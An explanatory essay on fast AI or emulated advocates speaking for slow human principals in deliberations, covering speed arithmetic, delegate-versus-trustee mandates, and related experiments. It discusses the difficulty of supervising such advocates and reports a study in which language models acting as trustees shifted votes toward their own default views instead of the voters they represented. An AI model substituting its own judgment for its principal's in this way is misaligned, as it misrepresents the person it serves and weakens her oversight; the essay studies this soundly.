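# Fast AI or emulated advocates for slow human principals in deliberation

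## Why a slow person might need a fast advocate

A fast advocate is an artificial intelligence, or a computer copy of a human mind, that argues for a person in a discussion too fast for that person to follow. This situation has not arisen yet, but suppose a group meets to settle a moral or political question, and some members think 100 times faster than a member who is a baseline human, meaning someone with an unmodified biological brain. While she sleeps for eight hours, the fast members do 800 hours of thinking, so she wakes having missed about 33 days of argument.

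Staying awake would not help her much, because she still could not really take part in the conversation. If she speaks for five minutes, her fast listeners experience it as more than eight hours, and they will probably do something else and read the transcript. By the time she has finished an objection, the others may have answered it, dropped the proposal and drafted two more.

An advocate would take part in the deliberation in place of a slow person, called its principal, and speak on her behalf at the speed of the other participants. For example, the advocate might think at 100 times human speed in a session that lasts 30 calendar days, while the principal can spare one hour a day for it. The session would then last more than eight years in the advocate's subjective time.

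### How fast a mind might run

The fast members could be AI systems or emulations, which are hypothetical working copies of particular people's brains running on computers. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes an emulation as closely mimicking the patterns of signals in one person's brain, and so keeping that person's mental habits and style. Its owner could make it think faster by paying for more hardware. Hanson expects the cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, up to at least a million times human speed, and treats 1,000 times human speed as typical.

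The case for such numbers starts from hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and that signals can travel faster in machines than along nerves. They conclude that, given enough hardware, digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. Clock speed doesn't translate directly into thinking speed, because a computer might need many ticks to compute one firing of one neuron. But even if it needs 10,000, a processor with a billion ticks a second could compute 100,000 firings a second, while a neuron seldom fires more than a few hundred times a second. With one processor per neuron, that is a speedup of some hundreds, enough for the worked example.

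A mind of this kind is usually called a speed superintelligence. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* defines it as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The best-known description comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reprints. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

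Time as the fast mind counts it is called subjective time. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, treat it as calendar time multiplied by the speed of the computation, so the conversions are simple:

| Speed ratio | Where the figure comes from | A five-minute speech lasts | A night's sleep lasts | A 30-day session lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | The worked example | 8 hours | 33 days | 8 years |
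| 1,000 | Hanson's typical speed | 3.5 days | 11 months | 82 years |
| 10,000 | Bostrom's slower case | 35 days | 9 years | 820 years |
| 1,000,000 | Bostrom's faster case | 9.5 years | 910 years | 82,000 years |

The multiplication is correct, but many of the inputs are speculative. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson assumes that someone can and works out the consequences. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, Fitch notes that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. The book's assumption that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrived already looks wrong, since AI has come much further than that with no emulation in sight. This hardly matters for the baseline human's problem, because fast AI systems would leave her behind just as surely as fast copies of people would.

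### A deliberation that might need to be fast

In the philosophical literature, the most likely setting for such a deliberation is the long reflection, a proposal that humanity work out what it values before it does anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Toby Ord describes it in *The Precipice* (2020). In extracts quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says its ultimate aim is to settle "which is the best kind of future for humanity". If people cannot settle this by reasoning, the aim becomes the best conciliation between the remaining views. Ord guesses that spending centuries or more on the long reflection would be worthwhile.

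William MacAskill had described the same idea two years earlier, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). Humanity would first bring the risk of its own extinction close to zero. Then perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value, which is little time for a species that may last billions of years. In another interview, excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill speaks of a million years, but nobody has a worked-out figure.

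A reflection of that length would need no fast advocates if it ran at human pace. But few people expect the world to stay as it is for 10,000 years, and fast minds could finish the reflection sooner. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* draws on work at the research organisation Forethought to argue that AI could at some point make more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. At the speed ratio in the worked example, MacAskill's 10,000 years of reflection would take a century, and a 300-year reflection would take three years. Speeding up a long reflection in this way would make it practical, but it would also exclude anyone who still thinks at human speed.

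How badly the speed gap shuts out slow people depends on how much of the deliberation is pure thought. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objects that any step of reasoning may be mistaken, so a long chain of steps that is never tested against the world is likely to go badly wrong, in morality as elsewhere. If that is right, the fast members would sometimes have to run trials, which take calendar time. While they waited for the results of a new school or a new law, the baseline human could catch up, though probably only a little, since the fast members could debate other questions in the meantime.

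Speed also affects who makes the decisions. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that a long reflection would be controlled by the kind of people who show up for it, who might then lose sympathy for anyone who had reflected less. Slow thinkers are an obvious group to lose that sympathy. MacAskill, in the interview that MichaelA excerpts, calls it reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them supply arguments while people make the judgments, perhaps handing over some of the deciding very gradually. That arrangement depends on people being able to take in the arguments, and they can take in only a small sample from AI systems working at 100 times human speed.

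### Making an absent person present

The baseline human needs what political theory calls representation. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin explains this as making present, in some sense, someone who is not literally present, and she takes the apparent contradiction seriously. A representative must act in the interest of the people represented and stay responsive to them, and those people must remain capable of judging and acting for themselves. A guardian looking after an infant therefore does not represent the infant in this sense. There is an old dispute about how closely representatives should follow instructions, between delegates, who say what their principals would say, and trustees, who use their own judgment.

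People used to be absent from deliberation mainly because of distance and numbers. Thomas Paine, in *Common Sense* (1776), imagined a small colony whose members all meet under a tree to make laws. As the colony grows, they become too many and live too far apart to meet every time, so they send a few of their number instead. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give much the same explanation in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025): citizens lack the time to follow every issue and would not all fit into the chamber.

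A gap in speed creates a different need for representation than the one Paine's colonists had. They could have gone to the assembly one at a time, and those who stayed at home could read about the debate a week later and be only a week behind. Someone who reads at human speed can never catch up with an assembly whose members think 100 times faster, because they add 100 days of argument every calendar day. She would need a representative even if she had a seat in the room and the whole month free.

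Distance would also matter again, because fast minds would notice signal delays. Hanson calculates that minds running at 1,000 times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk naturally. At 100 times human speed, the limit is about 150 kilometres. Between London and New York, minds at that speed would experience a pause of nearly four seconds after every remark, even if signals travelled at the speed of light. The advocate would therefore have to run on hardware near the others, and a principal who lived far away would be sending a deputy to a distant capital, much as Paine's colonists did.

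An equal vote is not enough to protect the baseline human. If she and every fast member have one vote each, she can vote against whatever the room produces. But by the time she votes, other people have chosen the question, written the options and discarded the alternatives. She may never learn that they discussed the option she wanted for a subjective week while one night passed for her. She might not get an equal vote, either. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and that votes weighted by speed seem feasible, though they would need intrusive monitoring. If that weighting applied to everyone in the worked example, the baseline human would have a hundredth of a fast member's vote.

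### From software agents to political proxies

The proposal that machines could fill this gap began with busy citizens rather than fast minds. In a 2018 TED talk, César Hidalgo, who studies how societies learn, suggested giving each citizen a personal software agent that would learn their political views and vote accordingly, so that a legislature could have as many members as the country had people.

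Schneier and Sanders apply the idea to the current generation of AI. They observe that elected representatives get only coarse signals about what voters want and have to extrapolate the rest. A personal proxy could learn a voter's preferences in much finer detail. It would question the voter only when past behaviour didn't make a position clear, so ballots could run to hundreds of items. In their most radical scenario, millions of proxies debate and vote on laws in a legislature, and call in their human owners on the issues those people care about most. Habermolt, the first public platform for deliberating through AI agents, existed by 2026.

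The legislature of proxies would create the speed problem, which neither Hidalgo nor Schneier and Sanders set out to solve. Millions of AI systems debating a bill would not need to stop while their owners slept. A citizen who took on a proxy to save time could find, a few years later, that they could no longer take part in the debate without it.

Schneier and Sanders warn that a proxy might misread its owner, lean towards the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. Their deepest worry is that an owner who leaves all the arguing to a proxy may mistake the proxy's version of her views for her own. People form their political preferences by learning and arguing, so they don't have finished ones for a machine to read. This problem is harder for a slow principal than for a busy one, who could choose to do the arguing herself.

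### Advocates and mediators

Much of the recent work on AI in deliberation concerns mediators, which work for the whole group and take no side, rather than advocates. The standard example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described in 2024. Participants write their opinions, and the system drafts many possible group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and returns the winner of this simulated election. The participants then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

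The predictions inside that system come close to representing people one by one, but its product is a single statement for everyone. The system succeeds when the group as a whole endorses that statement, whereas an advocate succeeds when its own principal's case has had a proper hearing, even if that makes agreement harder to reach. A fast deliberation might well benefit from both. A mediator alone would have no duty to press the baseline human's views, and it could work only from what she had managed to say. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a personal AI that helps its user evaluate arguments made by other AIs, but such an assistant advises her privately and she still has to speak for herself.

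Besides appointing an advocate, the group could slow its fast members to human pace, or the human could speed up, for instance by becoming an emulation.

An advocate lets everyone keep their own speed, but the difference in speed makes the advocate hard to supervise. In the worked example, the principal has one hour a day, and her advocate lives through 2,400 hours of debate each day. She cannot read everything it said, let alone everything it considered saying. Bostrom and Shulman note that even when an AI is trustworthy, people would find this hard to verify, especially if the AI is capable of sophisticated strategic thinking. A copy of the principal would start out with her values, but its reasoning would be no easier for her to follow. If she made the advocate wait for her approval before every move, it would miss the debate just as she does. If she lets it run between her daily hours,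 it has more than three months of its own time to make concessions, form alliances or change its mind before she can ask about any of it.

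## Working out what the principal can follow and how much to hand over

How much a principal must hand over depends on how much of the deliberation she can follow, and a few multiplications give a rough answer. The inputs are the speed ratio k, how fast people talk, and how fast they read. The speed ratio is the number of hours of thinking the fast members do in one calendar hour, which is 100 in the worked example.

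Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in double time*, give 150 words a minute as the usual speaking rate. Yuan, Liberman and Cieri (2006), in *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation*, report 164 for recorded telephone calls, dividing each speaker's words by the length of that speaker's turns. The lower figure slightly favours the principal. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300.

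### The share she can read

Suppose one member speaks at a time, at 150 words a minute, and the room never stops. At human speed that makes 216,000 words a day, and at speed ratio k it makes k times as many, so the worked example produces 21.6 million words a day. In her one hour the principal reads 238 × 60, or about 14,000 words. Her share of the proceedings is therefore:

share read = 14,280 ÷ (216,000 × k) = 6.6% ÷ k

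If the advocate runs 100 times faster than the principal (k = 100), she can read about 0.07% of each calendar day's transcript in an hour a day. At that rate, one calendar day's transcript would take her more than four years to read, and the whole session, which lasts 3,000 subjective days for the advocate, would take her 124 years.

Reading faster would barely change this. At 300 words a minute she would cover 0.08%. Brysbaert cites a review that concluded nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without losing much of the meaning. Even at that speed she would cover less than 0.3%. Spending more time reading would help more, but at 16 hours a day she would still see only about 1%.

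The figure of 21.6 million depends on how the room works. If emulations keep human habits and talk for only eight of every 24 subjective hours, her share triples to 0.2%. But a room split into ten committees would produce ten times as much, and AI systems that swap documents have no reason to take turns at 150 words a minute. I suspect 21.6 million is too low for most rooms of AI systems, but the conclusion is the same across the range.

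She does not need to read everything, and few legislators read the full record of their own chamber. But at k = 100, a summary that fits into her hour has to shrink the day's debate about 1,500 times, so whoever writes it largely decides what she knows about the debate. The same compression would reduce a 90,000-word book to 60 words. At k = 10, the book would get 600 words, about the length of a review.

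### What it costs to ask her something

Each question to the principal delays the room by k times her reply time, so five minutes of thought delays it as much as a five-minute speech. But most of the delay comes from waiting for her daily hour. The wait averages 11 calendar hours, or 46 subjective days, for a question that arises at a random time, and reaches 96 subjective days for one that arises just after her hour ends.

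If each question takes her five minutes, she can answer 12 a day, or one for every 200 hours of debate. That would leave her no time to read anything but the questions.

These delays matter less if the fast members can pause. Software can stop and restart, so a room of AI systems could pause while she thinks and lose only five calendar minutes. With a thousand slow principals, separate five-minute pauses would add up to three and a half days for every day of the session. One shared pause of an hour a day would take up only about 4% of the calendar. Every principal could answer questions while the debate is paused, but the transcript wouldn't be any shorter.

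### Where direct participation stops

The same sums at lower speeds show how quickly a person falls behind:

| Speed ratio k | Words a day | Share read in 1 hour | Share read in 16 hours | Cost of a five-minute reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 216,000 | 6.6% | all | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 432,000 | 3.3% | 53% | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 2.16 million | 0.7% | 11% | 50 minutes |
| 100 | 21.6 million | 0.07% | 1.1% | 8 hours 20 minutes |

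Someone with one hour a day misses most of a round-the-clock debate even if it runs at human speed. More free time would solve that problem. To isolate the effect of speed, suppose that the principal can attend full time and that the debate pauses while she sleeps.

She could probably follow at k = 2. The others would speak at 300 words a minute, about as fast as some of the speech that Murphy and colleagues tested. They showed 231 undergraduates two recorded lectures, on property valuation and the Roman Empire, without letting them pause or take notes. Students who watched at normal speed answered 65% of the questions correctly immediately afterwards, compared with 62% at double speed and 55% at two and a half times normal speed. People who had not seen the lectures got 41%. Only the drop at the highest speed was statistically significant. Earlier studies disagree about whether faster playback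 harms understanding, and a live moral argument is probably harder to follow than a recorded lecture.

Speaking would be harder for her than listening. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, a turn in conversation lasts just under two seconds on average, and the next speaker usually starts about 200 milliseconds after it ends. Composing a sentence takes well over a second, so people begin preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. At k = 2 the average turn would last less than a second, and she would seldom have her reply ready in time. A chair could solve this by holding the floor open for her.

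At k = 10, no chair could fix this. An average turn would last about a fifth of a second, roughly the fastest a person can react to an expected signal, and speech would arrive at 1,500 words a minute. The principal could still take part by correspondence if the room worked in written rounds. If she spent half an hour on a submission, the others would experience a five-hour wait, which a patient group might accept. At k = 100, they would wait two days. So live participation ends somewhere a little above k = 2, and written participation becomes impractical somewhere between 10 and 100, depending on how long the others will wait.

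### Three ways to divide the work

Between doing everything herself and handing everything over, the principal has some intermediate options. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three arrangements. Their Advisor recommends a move, and the human accepts or changes it. Their Coach waits for the human to draft a move and then criticises the draft. Their Delegate makes the move itself, and the human can read its reasons but cannot stop it. (This is not the instruction-following delegate of political theory.)

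What each arrangement demands of the principal determines how fast a room it can serve. Suppose that drafting a contribution and revising it after criticism takes her 40 minutes, and that judging a recommendation takes five. With one hour a day, she can manage one draft or 12 judgments. The subjective time between her moves would then be:

| Mode | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach: one draft a day | 2 days | 10 days | 100 days |
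| Advisor: 12 judgments a day | 4 hours | 20 hours | 8 days |
| Delegate: no action needed | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A Coach suits a deliberation at k = 2, and at k = 10 it could still help the principal write an occasional position paper. An Advisor remains useful at k = 10 for votes and formal proposals, but not for back-and-forth debate. At k = 100, an Advisor could bring her only a few major decisions, and an AI that acts alone would have to do the arguing.

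Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, divide the range more finely, by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the AI is, because a developer can require even a very capable system to consult its user before each action. A large speed gap leaves the developer much less freedom. The developer could still impose the rule at k = 100, but the advocate would make one move every eight subjective days while its opponents made thousands. The user can remain a consultant or approver only if the advocate consults rarely.

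### What happened when people could choose

Zhu and colleagues tested their three modes on 243 people in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, and the experimenters assigned each player a private value for each colour. Players took turns proposing trades, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A game lasted nine turns, and players earned bonuses for increasing the value of their chips. Everyone played one game with each mode, in random order, and could ignore the AI on any turn. The same language model powered all three modes, and when copies of it played each other, they did better than human groups.

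When asked which mode they would choose for another game, 44% of participants picked the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none. Many who chose the Advisor mentioned keeping control. People seem to feel the same way outside bargaining games. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 everyday uses of AI agents, and respondents often wanted the AI to do much of the work while a person kept some involvement or the final say.

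The players' favourite mode did little for their earnings. Human-only groups in an earlier study had captured 54% of the largest possible gain from trade. Access to the Advisor added less than one percentage point and access to the Coach less than three, and neither difference was significant. Access to the Delegate added about eight points, which is significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correcting for testing three modes (p = 0.10), so the evidence for the Delegate's advantage is only suggestive.

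Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". With the Advisor, players who asked for a proposal changed it 29% of the time, and more of them shrank the trade than enlarged it. With the Coach, only about 30% revised their offer after hearing the criticism, and when responding to other people's offers they stuck to their first decision 96% of the time. The Delegate's proposals went to the other players unaltered, and its games produced the most valuable trades. Time pressure may explain some of this. Players had 60 seconds a turn, and the model took more than ten of those to answer, leaving less time to weigh its advice. In a room at k = 100, a human's 60-second turn would last an hour and 40 minutes for everyone else.

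The Delegate's presence may also have helped people who didn't use it. Players who made all their own offers in Delegate games gained 21.6% more than players in human-only groups. One explanation is that the AI proposed larger trades that benefited both sides, so everyone received better offers. But the difference just misses significance even before correction (p = 0.054), and because players chose whether to use the AI, the better bargainers may have preferred to make their own offers. Zhu and colleagues also point out that Advisor games contained a similar number of valuable AI-written trades, yet players there who made their own offers showed no such benefit, which counts against the idea that good AI offers alone were enough to raise everyone's gains.

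Nobody in these games knew when an opponent was using AI, whereas an advocate in a deliberation would presumably have to disclose what it was. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured how such disclosure might affect bargaining. Its 2,234 participants, all human, split 12 points in groups of three, and any two could make a deal. Some players were labelled as AI on their opponents' screens. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less, and there was little evidence that describing them as acting for a human reduced the loss. Most of the gap came from worse terms in deals that included them, so guaranteeing them a place in the deal would not have protected them. The penalty was smaller where most players were labelled as AI, which is encouraging for an advocate deliberating mostly with other fast minds. But humans made every decision,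 so the experiment doesn't show how AI systems would treat one another.

### When the override is the point

The chip game is a poor model of moral argument because each player's values are fixed. A red chip worth 50 cents to a player stays worth 50 cents whatever anyone says. An AI that knows the values can calculate a good trade, and a player who rejects it usually loses money.

Suppose that an advocate, working from everything its principal has said about animals, agrees to a rule permitting some painful experiments. She reads the rule and refuses. Her override may correct the advocate's picture of her by revealing something she cares about that her earlier statements left out. It could equally come from squeamishness that she would get over after an hour's thought. Moral argument has no score, as the chip game does, to distinguish a correction from a mistake. People who think most overrides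 are mistakes will want to hand over more, while those who think overrides reveal what the principal values will want to keep her involved, even if that slows the deliberation.

There is a little evidence that involving the principal adds information. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied the platform of that name, where agents write opinions on behalf of their users. Opinions written from stored notes about the user were more alike than those written after interviewing the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents working from notes opened with the same phrase. The comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, and less variety doesn't prove less accuracy, but the model's own habits seem to have filled in for the users' views.

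Deliberation is also supposed to change the people who take part. Low and colleagues note that on their platform most of that change happens in the agents, because the humans are absent during the argument. A chip trader loses nothing by skipping the haggling, but someone who skips a moral argument may receive a conclusion that means nothing to her, even though she would have accepted it after hearing the reasons.

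Zhu and colleagues doubt that the filter was pure waste, even within the game. The cautious, equal swaps that people preferred can signal fairness and build trust. That trust has little time to be useful in nine turns, but it could matter a lot over eight subjective years.

Parts of a long deliberation would still resemble chip trading. Once the members know what they value and only need to divide resources or schedule trials, an advocate can bargain alone with much less risk of misrepresenting anyone. In the worked example, the principal has time for at most 360 five-minute decisions in the whole session, and she would do best to use them on questions where her own judgment is needed. The advocate would have to recognise those questions and stop to ask her. Letting her veto moves afterwards would run into the same delays.

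The principal can do more before the session opens, when no one is waiting for her. Drafting with a Coach for an hour a day takes seven hours over a week. Once the session is running at 100 times her speed, the same seven hours of work would keep the other participants waiting for 700 hours of their time.

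## Setting the mandate: delegate, trustee or a mixture

In those hours before the session, the principal drafts the advocate's mandate, the instructions and limits under which it acts. Most of a mandate is routine, but it is difficult to decide what the advocate should do if it comes to think that she is wrong. A delegate would still act on her view, while a trustee would act on its own view. Political theorists have argued over this choice for 250 years, mostly about members of parliament, and only some of their arguments apply to advocates.

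### Burke's objection to instructions

The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, from November 1774. Bristol had just elected Burke and one other member to Parliament. The other member told the voters that his will ought to be subservient to theirs, and Burke refused to promise the same.

Burke agreed that a representative should stay in close touch with the voters, give great weight to their wishes and always put their interests before his own. But he told the voters that a representative also owes them his own judgment, and betrays them if he gives it up to please them. Burke said the voters' will should prevail if government were only a matter of will, but he thought it was a matter of reason, which requires people to hear the arguments before they decide. A binding instruction settles the matter before the discussion starts, and leaves the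 decision to people who may be 300 miles from those who hear the arguments.

This objection gets stronger as the speed gap grows. If everyone in the worked example sent an advocate with binding instructions on every vote, no argument could change anyone's vote. A clerk with copies of the instructions could announce the results on the first morning, and the other eight subjective years of debate would be pointless. A principal who can read only 0.07% of the transcript is also further from the arguments than any Bristol merchant was.

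Another part of Burke's case transfers less well. He saw Parliament as the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests, each advocating against the others. He could therefore overrule his constituents in Bristol for the good of the whole. Whether a fast deliberation resembles that depends on the agenda. A group trying to work out which future would be best for humanity might share an interest in getting the answer right. Once it starts dividing up other star systems, it looks much more like a congress of ambassadors, and a principal who has sent a Burkean trustee may be the only one without an advocate.

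### The case for binding them anyway

The opposite of Burke's position is the imperative mandate, an instruction that a representative has no right to disobey. It dates from the Middle Ages, and modern states have mostly rejected it. No representative government founded since the end of the eighteenth century has made voters' instructions legally binding, and the French constitution declares any imperative mandate void.

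Some of the reasons for rejecting the delegate model don't apply to an advocate. A constituency contains thousands of people who disagree with each other and have no opinion on most bills. Pitkin asks how a legislator could deliberate or bargain as if he were several hundred thousand people. An advocate has only one principal, so it knows whose instructions to follow even if she contradicts herself.

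The case for instructions is also stronger where later control is weak. Voters can tolerate an independent representative partly because they can watch what he does and replace him. Burke held Bristol for six years and withdrew from the 1780 election when it was clear he would lose. Our principal's advocate would fit more than those six years into a single month. If she can't easily correct it during that month, she has more reason to settle its conduct beforehand.

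Burke assumed that the representative's mature judgment would be better than the voters' hasty opinion. That is plausible for a fast AI that has read everything relevant to a question of fact, but much less obvious on moral questions, where people disagree about what better judgment is. An instructed delegate at least ensures that the principal's own view is counted, even if it loses the vote.

The main difficulty for a strict delegate is running out of instructions. If the principal dictated without pause for all seven of her preparatory hours, at 150 words a minute, she would produce 63,000 words. The session will produce 648 million, so she would have supplied about one word of instruction for every 10,000 words of debate. Much of the debate will concern arguments she has never heard, including some that nobody had thought of when she was dictating.

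When such an argument comes up, the delegate can keep quiet, wait for her daily hour or guess. If it keeps quiet, she loses her influence, and if it waits, the deliberation moves on by 46 subjective days on average. So it will usually have to guess what she would say, which is ambiguous. Suppose someone argues that a rule she supports, against painful experiments on animals, would also stop research into diseases that cause animals far more pain. She might reject the argument on hearing a one-line summary but accept it after an evening of talking it through. If the delegate reports her first reaction, it is representing an opinion she might hold for only a few minutes. If it reports her later view, it is predicting the result of reasoning she hasn't done, which is close to what a trustee does.

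### Pitkin's limits

Pitkin gives an example of the same problem that involves no difference in speed. Someone represents Jones, who is bad with numbers, at a financial conference. If Jones had to decide for himself, he would despair and probably choose badly. His representative plainly has no duty to do the same. Acting for a person is therefore different from imitating them, even when there is only one person to represent.

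Pitkin took neither side in the controversy over delegates and trustees. According to the political scientists Andeweg and Thomassen, she considered it fruitless because representatives can neither fully match the demands of the people they represent nor separate completely from them. Her advice to theorists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes it, was to accept the contradiction and protect the autonomy of both representatives and the people they represent.

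That advice rules out the extremes and leaves a wide range between them. Pitkin lists several positions that theorists have held within it, and a speed ratio of 100 affects them very unevenly:

- The representative acts only on explicit instructions. This fails for the reason above: the instructions run out.
- The representative has some discretion, but consults before doing anything new or controversial. In a fast room almost everything is new, so the principal would face far more questions than she has time to answer.
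- The representative does what it thinks the principal would want until she sends instructions, which it then obeys. The advocate can work this way between her daily hours.
- The representative does what it thinks best, except where it has made promises. The advocate can work this way too, provided that she extracts the promises before the session.
- The representative is completely independent. Nothing about the speed gap prevents this, but the principal has no grounds for complaint afterwards.

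So the speed gap is most harmful when the advocate is meant to follow instructions closely. A principal who would prefer a strict delegate has to settle for one that guesses what they want and accepts corrections.

### Three questions in one

In 2009 the political scientist Andrew Rehfeld, in *Representation Rethought*, argued that the choice between delegate and trustee runs three separate questions together. One is whose good the representative seeks: everyone's, or only that of the people represented. Another is whose judgment the representative relies on to work out what that good requires. The last is how far the representative responds to sanctions, such as the threat of removal. Two answers to each question give eight types of representative. The right-hand column applies them to advocates:

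| Whose good | Whose judgment | Responds to sanction | What the advocate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Advocate's | Little | Argues for what it thinks best for all; this is Burke's ideal |
| Everyone's | Advocate's | Strongly | Does the same, but gives way when dismissal looks likely |
| Everyone's | Principal's | Little | Promotes her idea of the common good out of duty |
| Everyone's | Principal's | Strongly | Promotes her idea of the common good to keep its post |
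| Principal's | Advocate's | Little | Looks after her as the trustee of a family fund would |
| Principal's | Advocate's | Strongly | Decides what is good for her, but worries about displeasing her |
| Principal's | Principal's | Little | Carries out her wishes for her own benefit out of duty |
| Principal's | Principal's | Strongly | Carries out her wishes to keep its post; this is the textbook delegate |

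The old terms "delegate" and "trustee" obscure some useful combinations. A principal might care a great deal about the common good but trust nobody else's idea of it, in which case she would want an advocate from the third or fourth row. Burke's speech leaves out this option because he treats concern for the whole nation and reliance on the representative's own judgment as inseparable.

Rehfeld also separates all three questions from the question of who holds authority, which allows for what he calls instructed trustees and independent delegates. If a principal orders her advocate to use its own judgment, the advocate is an instructed trustee. If the advocate has full legal freedom but chooses to vote as she would, it is an independent delegate. A detailed mandate therefore doesn't commit her to the delegate model, since most of its clauses could describe how the advocate should use its discretion.

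The speed gap mainly affects the third question. A threat of dismissal works on a politician who expects voters to notice a betrayal and punish it. The principal in the worked example can act once a day, after 100 subjective days have passed for her advocate, and she will have noticed very little. Between her visits, rows that differ only in their response to sanctions are nearly equivalent. An AI might still behave carefully because it expects a later review, but it is unclear whether dismissal matters to an AI as it did to Burke. The principal would be unwise to rely on the threat of dismissal, so she has to get the first two answers right at the start.

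### An advocate that already agrees

The obvious remedy for weak sanctions is to choose an advocate that doesn't need them. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, calls such a representative gyroscopic, because they keep to their own direction. Voters elect someone who already wants what they want, and don't try to change what that person does in office. Mansbridge compares this to betting on a racehorse that wants to run, which is a better bet than one that needs the whip.

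A gyroscopic representative relies on its own judgment, as Burke's trustee does, but doesn't claim to be wiser than the voters. Such politicians often present themselves as just like the people who elect them, which Burke never did. They also don't have to serve the whole nation, so voters could pick someone whose one fixed aim is to win benefits for a particular group.

An advocate who shares her values suits a slow principal because she can choose it before the session starts. It can also use those values to respond to an unfamiliar argument, which a strict delegate's instructions would not cover.

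Mansbridge attaches two conditions, and an advocate might fail either of them. First, the representative must want, for reasons independent of the voters' control, to act much as they would like. Politicians get their convictions from upbringing, party and experience, but an AI gets its convictions from whoever trained it, so someone would have to give it the principal's values deliberately, unless the advocate were an emulated copy of her. Second, the voters must have good information about what motivates the representative, or a record of past conduct from which to infer it. A senator may have 20 years of votes to examine, whereas a newly made advocate has no record. Even a good record of representing other people would be of limited help to the principal, because it shows that the advocate can hold those people's values rather than hers.

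Part of the argument for leaving such representatives alone rests on human psychology, because outside control can crowd out people's wish to do a job well. Mansbridge cites experiments in which people solved puzzles over three sessions. The experimenters paid some of them in the second session. In the third, when the pay had stopped and nobody was watching, that group did fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid. An emulation might react in the same way because it is a copy of a human mind. There is no particular reason to expect this of an AI, so a principal with an AI advocate loses less by keeping some control.

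Mansbridge argues that even human gyroscopic representatives should explain their actions to voters, who need to be able to remove them fairly easily. In later work, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Mansbridge describes a two-way version of this, in which each side questions the other to find out whether they still agree and whether their grounds for agreeing have changed. Such questioning would be a sensible use of the principal's daily hour. It takes far less time than reading transcripts, and she may change her own mind during it.

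### Testing AI models in both roles

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how current AI systems behave when told to act as a delegate or a trustee. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, each with a detailed biography. Four language models then voted on behalf of these people on ten contested proposals, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as keeping fluoride in drinking water. Each proposal also appeared in a reworded form that took the opposite side.

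As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it never voted directly. It scored from 0 to 100 how good a "yes" and a "no" result would be for that person, in the short term and in the long term, and a formula combined the scores:

value of a result = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the trustee votes for whichever result has the higher value. A second version replaced the two scores with six, one for each five-year period over the next 30 years, and discounted the later periods.

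One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, a model acting as her delegate voted no, because she believes in individual responsibility and market solutions. As her trustee, it scored "yes" at 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50. Somebody other than Maria chose α, the weight on the short term, and "yes" wins whenever α is below one half.

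Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its default view, meaning how it would vote for the good of society with no voter in mind. On the contested proposals, every model moved towards its own default when it acted as a trustee weighted towards the long term:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's default | Trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
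| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support across the four models for increasing immigration into the United States rose from 59% among the delegates to 92% among the trustees. Most of the overall movement came from voters who initially disagreed with the models. Votes cast on behalf of Republicans matched the default 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees, while the figure for Democrats fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

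On the five proposals with an expert consensus, the models' defaults agreed with the experts, so the same pull did some good. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini, however, moved away from the experts on average, mainly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

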